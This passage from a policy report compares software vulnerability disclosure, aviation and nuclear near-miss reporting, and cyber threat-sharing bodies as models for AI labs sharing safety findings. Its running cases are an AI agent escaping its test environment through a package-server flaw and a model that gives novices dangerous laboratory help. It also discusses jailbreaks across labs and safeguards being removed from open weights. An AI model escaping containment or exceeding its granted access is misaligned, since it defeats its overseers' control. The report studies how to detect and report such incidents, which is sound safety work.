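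The alert would still leave each receiver with five possible sources. An intermediary that also ran its own tests could hide the source a little better, because the escape might have happened during those tests. AISI's experience makes that quite believable.

The form should leave out why the alarm took 40 minutes. Other labs can install the same alarm without knowing the reason, and no court can force an intermediary to hand over an explanation it never received. If the cause seemed to lie in the agent's training, the lab could invite investigators in after sending the alert.

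The intermediary can also collect replies. If two other labs find the same gap, it can tell everyone that three of the six were exposed, without naming them. No lab could learn this from its own logs, and knowing it might persuade a lab that had put off the repair to go ahead. But if the gap is in a commercial product that thousands of other companies use, the intermediary would have to decide whether to tell the product's maker before the labs, since each additional person who knows about an open gap might exploit it.

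## Does vulnerability disclosure work for a dangerous capability?

If a lab's agent escapes through a flaw in a commercial product, the rules of coordinated disclosure already cover who should hear first and how long everyone else should wait (the embargo). Labs could use these rules almost unchanged for many near misses, and for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. They would have more trouble applying them to a dangerous capability, because no patch removes it and publishing the details may never become safe.

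### How software companies handle a flaw

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors have the same flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC checks the report and, if it decides to help, contacts the vendor and starts planning a public notice. It turns down some valid reports because they are minor or its staff are too busy.

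The notice usually includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public label for one flaw. A hospital's IT staff can look up the number to see which versions of a product have the flaw and which version fixes it.

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted fixed disclosure deadlines because researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the date, and many fixes had taken more than six months. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws it reported. The team withholds its reports on other companies' products from nearly everyone else at Google until publication, rather like a clean team inside a competitor.

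Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally makes a flaw public after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero allows 90 days, but Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that this will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic will cut its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Both Google and Anthropic aim for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

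Embargoes are getting shorter because AI has made software flaws harder to keep secret. When one model can find a bug, other models increasingly can too. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to wait after a fix. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Labs should expect the same problem with their own findings, since a rival may make the same discovery before the embargo ends.

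### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known case of competitors keeping a shared secret involved Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. A malicious program could use the traces this left behind to read passwords and other data it wasn't allowed to access. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

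Project Zero told all three companies about the flaws on 1 June 2017, and academic teams found the same flaws independently. The chipmakers couldn't protect users alone, so operating-system developers and the largest cloud companies had to be told in confidence. The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change to how the system handles memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and in doing so hinted at the kind of attack it would stop. The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on 2 January. Google and the other researchers released the details the next day, 216 days after the first report. Project Zero lists ten extensions among 2,103 cases, and this was the longest.

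Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, complained that only the biggest firms had time to prepare. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. CERT/CC didn't know either. Its first public notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this to recommend software updates instead.

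Project Zero now generally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Six labs would be a much smaller group than the one that knew about Meltdown before it was made public. But the chipmakers had a strong reason to stay quiet, since each needed time to protect its own customers. AMD was less exposed to Meltdown, so it had less to gain from silence. A lab whose models lacked the ability described in a warning would be in a similar position, and might even want customers to know that its models lacked it.

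### Jailbreaks that work on several models

A jailbreak that works on several labs' models is much like a shared processor flaw. Each lab can reproduce the attack, then change its filters or retrain its model. Labs have an advantage over chipmakers, because a fix to a model on the lab's own servers reaches every user at once and gives attackers no patch to study. Labs lose this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

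The finder's main difficulty is reaching all the labs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, but an outside researcher who tells one lab can't count on the others hearing about it.

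Ordinary security channels don't solve this. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sensibly calls for telling every maintainer before the public when a flaw affects many software projects. But that rule covers flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. Someone who finds a jailbreak in Claude falls under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sends jailbreak reports to a different address from reports of security flaws.

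Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It accepts every kind of flaw, in line with a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, including behaviour that violates a safety policy but involves no computer break-in. Only six fields are compulsory. The system doesn't store reports centrally, so attackers have no collection of unfixed flaws to steal. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. No results yet show whether the form leads to faster fixes.

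If all the labs learn of a jailbreak on the same day, an embargo of about 30 days seems reasonable. Some labs would probably need less, and a longer embargo would give attackers more time to find the jailbreak themselves.

### What would count as a fix for a capability?

A CVE record can state that version 4.1 of a program has a flaw and version 4.2 doesn't. Nobody could write such a record for skill at hazardous laboratory work, because better elicitation might reveal the same skill in a model that a lab released a year ago and thought harmless, and cheaper models will probably acquire it later. The lab also may not want to remove the skill, since it helps legitimate scientists too.

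*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities to dangerous AI capabilities, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. A finder, such as a lab or an outside evaluator, sends evidence of the capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator passes serious reports to defenders, including government agencies, other AI companies and firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

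Defenders have time to prepare only while malicious actors don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues list many things defenders could do in the meantime. Labs could treat safeguards, restricted release or preparation by outside defenders as the equivalent of a patch.

Safeguards are the closest thing to a patch for a dangerous capability. A lab can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch the answers that get through. The labs could call the danger fixed once every lab with a similar model had safeguards that outside testers couldn't easily defeat. But a new jailbreak could defeat those safeguards overnight, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train the refusals out of it.

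Restricted release works faster, because a lab can refuse to sell the model to most people. It stops working when another developer offers the same ability more freely. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's testing center, found that the open-weight Chinese model, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Restricting Opus 4.6 would therefore have delayed wide access to those abilities by about four months.

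Outside defenders can provide more permanent protection. Once maintainers have patched a software flaw and users have installed the update, it hardly matters how many models can find the flaw. Biological threats are harder to defend against. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that DNA companies could develop screening that doesn't depend only on a sequence's resemblance to known pathogens. This would help, but a novice might not need to order any suspicious DNA, and society can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. Staged disclosure is therefore more likely to work for hacking than for biology, and Anthropic tried it in 2026.

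### The staged release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners that would use the model for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations received access.

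Anthropic told the public about the capability immediately but released details of the flaws more slowly. It described a few that maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. For many others it published only a hash of the description, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm what the company knew in April.

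In October, Anthropic widened access by offering three levels to qualified security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

O'Brien and colleagues had imagined a very similar event two years earlier. In their scenario, a lab discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells a government coordinator. Federal agencies and the lab use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later a hostile state builds a comparable model, but its attacks have little effect.

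Anthropic talked to US officials too, but it announced the capability publicly, so attackers also knew what was coming. The head start was also much shorter than a year. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the model's weights for two weeks. It then released them for anyone to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). So less than five months after the Mythos announcement, attackers could download a strong hacking model.

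Open-source maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic disclosed to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) put the company's May count at 1,596 disclosed flaws, of which 97 (6%) had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (12%). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026), published by the security company VulnCheck, reported that only 217 were marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Of the 442 Anthropic-discovered flaws with CVE numbers, Garrity knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The low number of known exploits is some comfort, but defenders were well behind in each count, and finding more flaws would not have helped them catch up.

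When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published the model's benchmark scores and explained that the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, but it did not publish the training recipe. Rival labs could infer that their own next models might develop the same ability, which is a useful warning, but they also learned what scores to beat.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build models themselves, could also try Mythos Preview directly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that partners shared information and best practices with each other. OpenAI and Meta were not among the named launch partners. If only chosen partners get the full warning, other labs have the same complaint as the small cloud companies did in 2018. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

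OpenAI soon caught up. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models, so the two companies have similar restrictions. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

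Garrity wondered whether the launch of Glasswing was largely marketing. Any lab that announces its own model's dangerous skill invites that suspicion, but outsiders can at least check the patched bugs and hashes.

### The evaluation case: a deadline for answers

In the evaluation case, the lab has a trial result about novices and laboratory work rather than bugs to report to maintainers. It would begin coordinated disclosure by privately messaging the other labs' safety staff and a government coordinator, without including the elicitation method.

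The deadlines used for software vulnerabilities fit this case badly. A hands-on trial takes about 56 days, so an embargo of 30 or 45 days would end before any rival had finished one. A 90-day embargo would leave 34 days to add safeguards, but it would also use up at least half of the American labs' lead over foreign ones.

Publication would also be a poor way to put pressure on an AI lab. Software vendors hurry to fix a flaw because customers will blame them if it becomes public before the patch. If a coordinator published a way to get dangerous biological help from a model, the possible victims would include people who had never used one.

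The labs could keep a deadline but change what happens when it expires. Each lab would have 90 days to tell the coordinator whether its models had the ability and what safeguards it had added. The coordinator would then publish a general statement that frontier models can help novices with this kind of work, along with the names of any labs that hadn't answered. This would embarrass a slow lab without revealing the method, which would have no publication date.

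An earlier public notice would be riskier. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would start publishing a bare notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, the product and the dates. Attackers learn little from this, because all complex software has flaws. They would learn much more from a notice that a particular lab had reported a biological capability, possibly including which model to steal.

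### The near-miss case: a workaround before the patch

In the near-miss case, suppose the agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in a commercial package server. The lab should send the server's maker a full report and, on the same day, send the other labs a workaround, such as limiting the server's connections to a short list of addresses. The workaround may reveal roughly where the flaw is, but not how to exploit it. Other labs could apply it within hours, while the maker might need weeks to produce a patch.

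The embargo should be short because another lab's agent could find the same hole at any time. A sensible starting point would be seven days, the usual target when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even though no person intended an attack here. If the maker needs longer, the labs will at least have the workaround.

If the lab had simply set up the server badly, there would be no vendor to wait for. The lab could warn the other labs immediately and publish the lesson once they had checked their own settings.

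However, coordinated disclosure does not protect the lab from lawsuits. A dated report to the maker shows when the lab learned of the flaw, and a court could compare that date with what the lab's agents did next.

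## Can AI labs copy aviation's near-miss reporting?

American pilots who promptly report their own honest mistakes can avoid a fine or a suspension, a greater benefit than coordinated disclosure offers an AI lab. In return, the rest of aviation learns from thousands of incidents a month. Labs could copy much of this procedure for reporting near misses. But there are only about six large labs, so removing the sender's name would hide far less than it does among pilots. The nuclear industry has fewer operators than aviation, and its reporting system is better suited to small numbers, but that system lets competitors' staff inspect one another's plants.

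### How a pilot's report becomes a warning

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

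The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and it admitted that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). So the FAA paid NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

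The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names still on it.
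3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. Urgent hazards go out as alert bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original.
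6. Selected reports go into a public database, and excerpts appear in a monthly newsletter.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but its notices can lead to changes. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. Most reports don't lead to an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246.

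NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines forward 85% of them from their own systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, so cost is unlikely to stop AI labs from copying the system.

### What the immunity covers

A pilot who has broken a rule must file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

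- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA also promises not to use the report as evidence, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It can still act on evidence from other sources, such as radar records.

The near-miss case would meet the first two conditions, because the lab didn't intend its agent to gain network access and nobody was harmed. The third would be a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have had to look into so many episodes that a lab could easily lose its protection on the first day and have none for the next five years. A version for labs should exclude labs that repeat a failure they have already reported, so that they have a reason to fix each one. It should also require a report within one day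 instead of ten.

A larger difference is that ASRS protects individuals, not companies, and its reports come only from individuals, according to NASA's filing. The waiver covers FAA penalties but doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing an airline. Labs fear lawsuits at least as much as fines, so they would need broader protection than pilots have. Aviation's rules would give them no protection for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, because it did real damage.

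Immunity is also worth less to a lab that believes nobody else saw its agent escape. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's error without a report, while outsiders often know nothing about an AI incident until the company discloses it. He also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the deal pilots get after so many containment failures.

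### How competing airlines pool their data

ASRS depends on people noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Airlines also record their flights automatically, and in 2007 they began pooling those records with the FAA through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs ASIAS.

Under the rules in ASIAS's *Mission*, each airline owns the data it submits, and no other member can access that data directly. Members may use the results only for safety, not to punish anyone. MITRE removes identifying details, combines flight recordings with written reports and radar data, and looks for hazards that no single airline could spot. It also produces benchmarks that let an airline compare its record with the group average. For example, an airline can learn that its crews get more terrain warnings than average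 without learning which rival gets the fewest.

Findings then go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government and industry representatives that agrees on voluntary fixes. According to ASIAS's *History*, an analysis of terrain warnings led CAST to adopt three such fixes. Progress can be slow. A new approach route at Denver, introduced in 2022 to keep aircraft on neighbouring runways further apart, took a decade of work.

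ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators of all kinds. Members share few commercial secrets, because a record of how an airline's pilots land reveals little about its fares or planned routes. Airlines also use standard aircraft, so a fault that one airline finds probably matters to others flying the same model, and naming the model doesn't reveal who found the fault.

Labs design their own models but run them on much of the same software, such as package servers and the programs that isolate one task from another. Reports about this software would be useful to other labs, much as a report about an aircraft model is useful to other airlines that fly it. A report about how one lab's training method affected its agent would be harder for other labs to use.

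### Did the reporting prevent crashes?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began in 1997, the year after two crashes killed 340 people, aiming to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80%. Ten years later it reported that the rate had fallen by 83%. That figure is weak evidence that any particular part of the system works, though supporters of aviation-style reporting like to cite it.

ASIAS can't have caused the fall, because it started in the same autumn that CAST announced the result. CAST's share is unclear. A document on lessons from aviation published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The fixes were meant for the whole industry, so there was no comparable group of airlines without them. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the rate a lot, and a programme that starts after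 an unusually bad year will tend to see an improvement anyway. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

Counting near misses would be a better way to test a fix than counting crashes, because near misses are much more common. Analysts could compare how often a particular cockpit alarm sounds before and after a fix. Labs could do the same with their agents' attempts to get through a barrier.

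Reports can also pile up without preventing anything. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress what the National Transportation Safety Board had found in the data from before the crash:

- In under five years, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through one airline reporting programme alone.
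- Helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.
- An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision.

ASIAS had access to some of the position data but wasn't actively monitoring them. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS. Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

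Fifty years after TWA 514, the people who could have fixed the problem still weren't hearing about it. Wei and Heim treat what happens after a report as a separate design choice from who reports and whether they stay anonymous, and the collision is a good reason to do the same. A reporting system for AI labs should assign someone to find out who can act on each report and check that they do.

The Washington figures also show how much voluntary reports miss. The 85 reports average about 1.5 a month, while collision alarms telling pilots to manoeuvre sounded about 15 times a month near the airport. The two counts don't cover exactly the same events, but the gap is large. Labs that rely on engineers to write up near misses will probably undercount them badly too, so they should also search their agents' logs automatically.

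### Is the nuclear industry a closer match?

The American nuclear industry had a case like TWA 514. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same type of failure, followed by the same mistake, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had never heard about the Ohio event.

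The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the accident. Every American company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO circulates lessons from events at individual plants, but its main tool is inspection. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with the industry's best practice. INPO grades the plant and gives its findings to the company's chief executive in confidence. The public never sees the grade, but a bad one can raise what the company pays for insurance, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

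About 20 companies run all the American nuclear plants, so the industry is much closer in size to a group of six labs than to thousands of pilots. INPO relies on keeping its findings within the industry rather than on anonymity, since inspectors know which plant they are in. Nuclear companies also have a strong shared interest in safety, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against all of them. Labs have a similar interest, as the response to the summer 2026 break-ins showed.

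But nuclear companies have much less to hide from each other than AI labs do. When they founded INPO, nearly all were regulated monopolies with their own territories. Some now compete to sell electricity, but one company can't take another's customers by learning how it trains its control-room staff. An AI lab could gain a great deal from two weeks inside a rival, especially if it saw the rival's elicitation methods.

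Peer inspection could still work if it covered only containment and not the models themselves. A small team of security engineers could check a lab's network barriers, alarms and procedure for stopping an agent. These are what matter in the near-miss case, and they contain few trade secrets. The team could find the gap in the package server before an agent did. Inspectors who visited every lab could also carry lessons from one to another without a written report that might leak.

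However, INPO has a regulator behind it. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Confidential pressure from peers can fail when a company's leaders ignore it, and no AI regulator has comparable power to shut down a lab's test environment. INPO is the closer match in size, but weak competition and a strong regulator are two of the things that make it work, and the labs would have to copy it without either.

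### Removing the lab from the near-miss report

In the near-miss case, suppose again that the agent got out through a server meant only to supply software packages. The lab's record would contain far more than its rivals need, so an analyst working the way NASA's analysts do would have to decide what to cut.

| Detail in the lab's record | What it could give away | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
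| Model name and size | The sender, and an unreleased product | Write "an AI agent" |
| What the lab was training the agent to do | Commercial plans | Cut |
| Type of chip and cloud provider | The sender, if few labs use them | Cut |
| Exact time of the escape | The sender, if rivals noticed an interruption in its services | Cut |
| The 40 minutes before staff stopped the agent | Weak monitoring, which could interest a court | Cut |
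| Make of package server | The sender, if few labs use it | Keep only if the product itself has a flaw |
| How the agent got out | Very little | Keep |
| The sign that revealed it | Very little | Keep |

Details in a report can identify the sender more easily together than separately. With six labs taking part, each rival starts with five suspects. If the report names a package server that only three of the five use, three remain. If it also mentions a type of chip that only one of those three has, the rival knows who sent it. The analyst therefore has to count how many labs fit the whole report, and remove details until all six do.

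The finished report might read:

> During a test, an AI agent meant to have no internet access found that a software package server would forward its requests to any address. Staff saw unusual traffic from the server and stopped the agent. They know of no harm. Other developers should try to reach an outside address through their own package servers from inside the test environment, and set an alarm for any address the server has not contacted before.

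The report is still useful without identifying details. An engineer at another lab could run the check in an afternoon, and knowing the model's name wouldn't help. Removing those details mainly loses any explanation that lies in how the agent was trained. The analyst could phone the lab, as NASA's analysts phone people who file reports, and ask whether any part of that explanation would apply to other labs.

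Even this report leaves each rival with a one-in-five chance of guessing the sender at random. Removing more details can't lower that chance, and gossip could easily raise it. ASIAS lists 45 commercial airlines, so a member airline guessing who sent a finding would start with 44 suspects. The labs could get closer to that number by sharing reports with other organisations that test agents, such as cloud providers, security companies and universities, any of which could have sent the report above. This wouldn't help with an event that could only happen in frontier training, because everyone would know that the sender was one of the six labs.

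### Proposals for an AI version

ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a voluntary, confidential federal hub modelled partly on ASRS. Reporters could give extensive detail, though the forms would require very little, and they could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. ARI, an advocacy group, argued that existing AI incident databases mostly collect events the media have already covered because they can't legally guarantee confidentiality. That seems right, since a lab has little reason to disclose an incident that isn't public without such a guarantee.

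The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the proposal on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a precedent and lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. None of those five belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so SAFE would need to attract the frontier labs, whose near misses matter most.

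Members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
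- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
- They report on their fixes within 90 days.

This timetable works better for an attack than for a near miss. In the near-miss case no outside organisation was affected, so the lab would not have to tell anyone outside for four business days. Other labs at risk from the same weakness would wait longer, until SAFE had analysed the report. The draft needs a faster alert for anyone who might share the weakness, though four business days is reasonable for a fuller account.

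Unlike ASRS, SAFE offers reporting companies no formal legal protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This may be true of security companies, which are used to exchanging information about attackers. It is much less certain that a lab would want to describe its own failure, especially when a public report could follow within 30 days.

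Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID article, is a pilot and former United Nations official who has filed an ASRS report. He objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because participating companies would run it and governments could only observe. He would follow ASRS in keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. His proposal suits most containment failures once labs have fixed the weakness that caused them, and it would let smaller developers learn from them too.

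SAFE's most promising idea may be to publish reusable tests and detection rules. A short program that tries to reach an outside address through a package server would show a lab whether it has the problem. The program needn't mention any incident and would be even harder to trace than the written report.

### The evaluation case

Aviation's methods are less useful to an AI lab whose unreleased model more than doubles novices' success at laboratory work. The lab has broken no rule by discovering this, so immunity from penalties gives it little reason to report. Removing its name from the report doesn't help much either, because the finding itself reveals that somebody has a strong new model.

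Pooled benchmarks can hide a dangerous result. Suppose all six labs ran the same trial, and their models multiplied novices' success by 2.25, 1.3, 1.2, 1.15, 1.1 and 1.0. An ASIAS-style benchmark would give the average, 1.33, which seems mild and hides the worrying 2.25. Reporting the highest figure instead would warn the labs, but it would also tell five of them that a competitor was well ahead. Airlines can learn from averages because many of their hazards are common to the whole industry, but with dangerous capabilities the exceptional result is usually the important one.

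The labs would also need to measure the same thing. Even in aviation, Homendy reported, there was no standard definition of when two aircraft are "too close", and the safety board asked the FAA to create one. A 2.25-fold effect on one lab's stand-in task might correspond to a much smaller effect on another's, so the labs would learn little from pooling today's results.

CAST is the most useful part of the aviation system for labs to copy here. A joint group of labs and government scientists could agree on a standard trial and on safeguards that every lab should consider, without asking any lab for its results. But CAST began by studying past crashes, which investigators had already described in detail. There is no comparable record of novices using AI models to make biological weapons, so the group would have to rely largely on judgement to choose its first tests, unless a lab was willing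 to tell it what to look for.

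## What have the cybersecurity sharing bodies achieved?

Banks, hospitals and other businesses have warned their competitors about hackers for more than 25 years through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Hospitals kept warning each other through their ISAC even when a law protecting the practice lapsed. The US government's automated version has a worse record because few participants contributed to it and many found that its warnings lacked the detail they needed to act. AI labs could borrow a good deal from these systems for sharing near misses, but much less for sharing evaluation results.

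### How competing banks warn each other

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the industries behind essential services to share warnings about attacks. Financial firms founded FS-ISAC, one of the first sharing centers, in 1999. Others now serve sectors such as water and healthcare, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

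Banks have good reason to cooperate because criminals often use the same tools against one bank after another. A bank can also describe an attack without revealing anything about its loans or fees. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing body, charges larger firms more for membership, so small banks can afford to join. Members can submit reports under their own names or anonymously. Because FS-ISAC has thousands of members, an anonymous report is much harder to trace to its sender than it would be in a group of six labs.

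The sender also labels each message to show how widely recipients may share it, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention among security teams worldwide.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
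| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels limit who may read a message, but not what readers may do with it. That is enough for banks because a criminal's network address has no commercial use. Labs would also need a rule about use, like the one in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

### One warning's route

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment, and the computer starts contacting 203.0.113.7, an address that criminals control. The warning might travel like this:

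1. The bank blocks the address and sends it to FS-ISAC with the time of the attack and the name of the malicious file. It submits the report anonymously and marks it AMBER.
2. FS-ISAC passes the report to its members. A second bank searches its records, finds that two of its own computers contacted the address overnight, and disconnects them.
3. The first bank agrees to a wider release, and FS-ISAC sends the address to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). This is a free service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run since 2016. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as this address.
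4. Software checks the file for personal information, and a person reviews anything it flags. CISA conceals who sent the indicator and adds a score to help recipients decide whether to use it.
5. AIS sends the indicator to participants' servers, which can pass it straight to their security equipment.

The second bank got its answer from one search, without needing to know who sent the warning or how the first bank's systems worked. If the address had been harmless, the bank would have lost a few minutes and perhaps blocked a website for no reason.

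### The government's automated programme

The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed AIS every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals:

| Year | Indicators shared (millions) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
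| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

The number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal participant that had shared about 9 million stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity company that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals probably count many indicators twice, because AIS puts the same ones in both feeds.

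Most participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the DHS programme for exchanging cyber threat indicators, received indicators without sharing any. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Large AI labs would contribute at a higher rate, since many organisations joined AIS just to receive warnings, and every large lab has findings of its own. But a group of six labs could easily come to depend on one or two members for most of its warnings, and would lose them if those members left.

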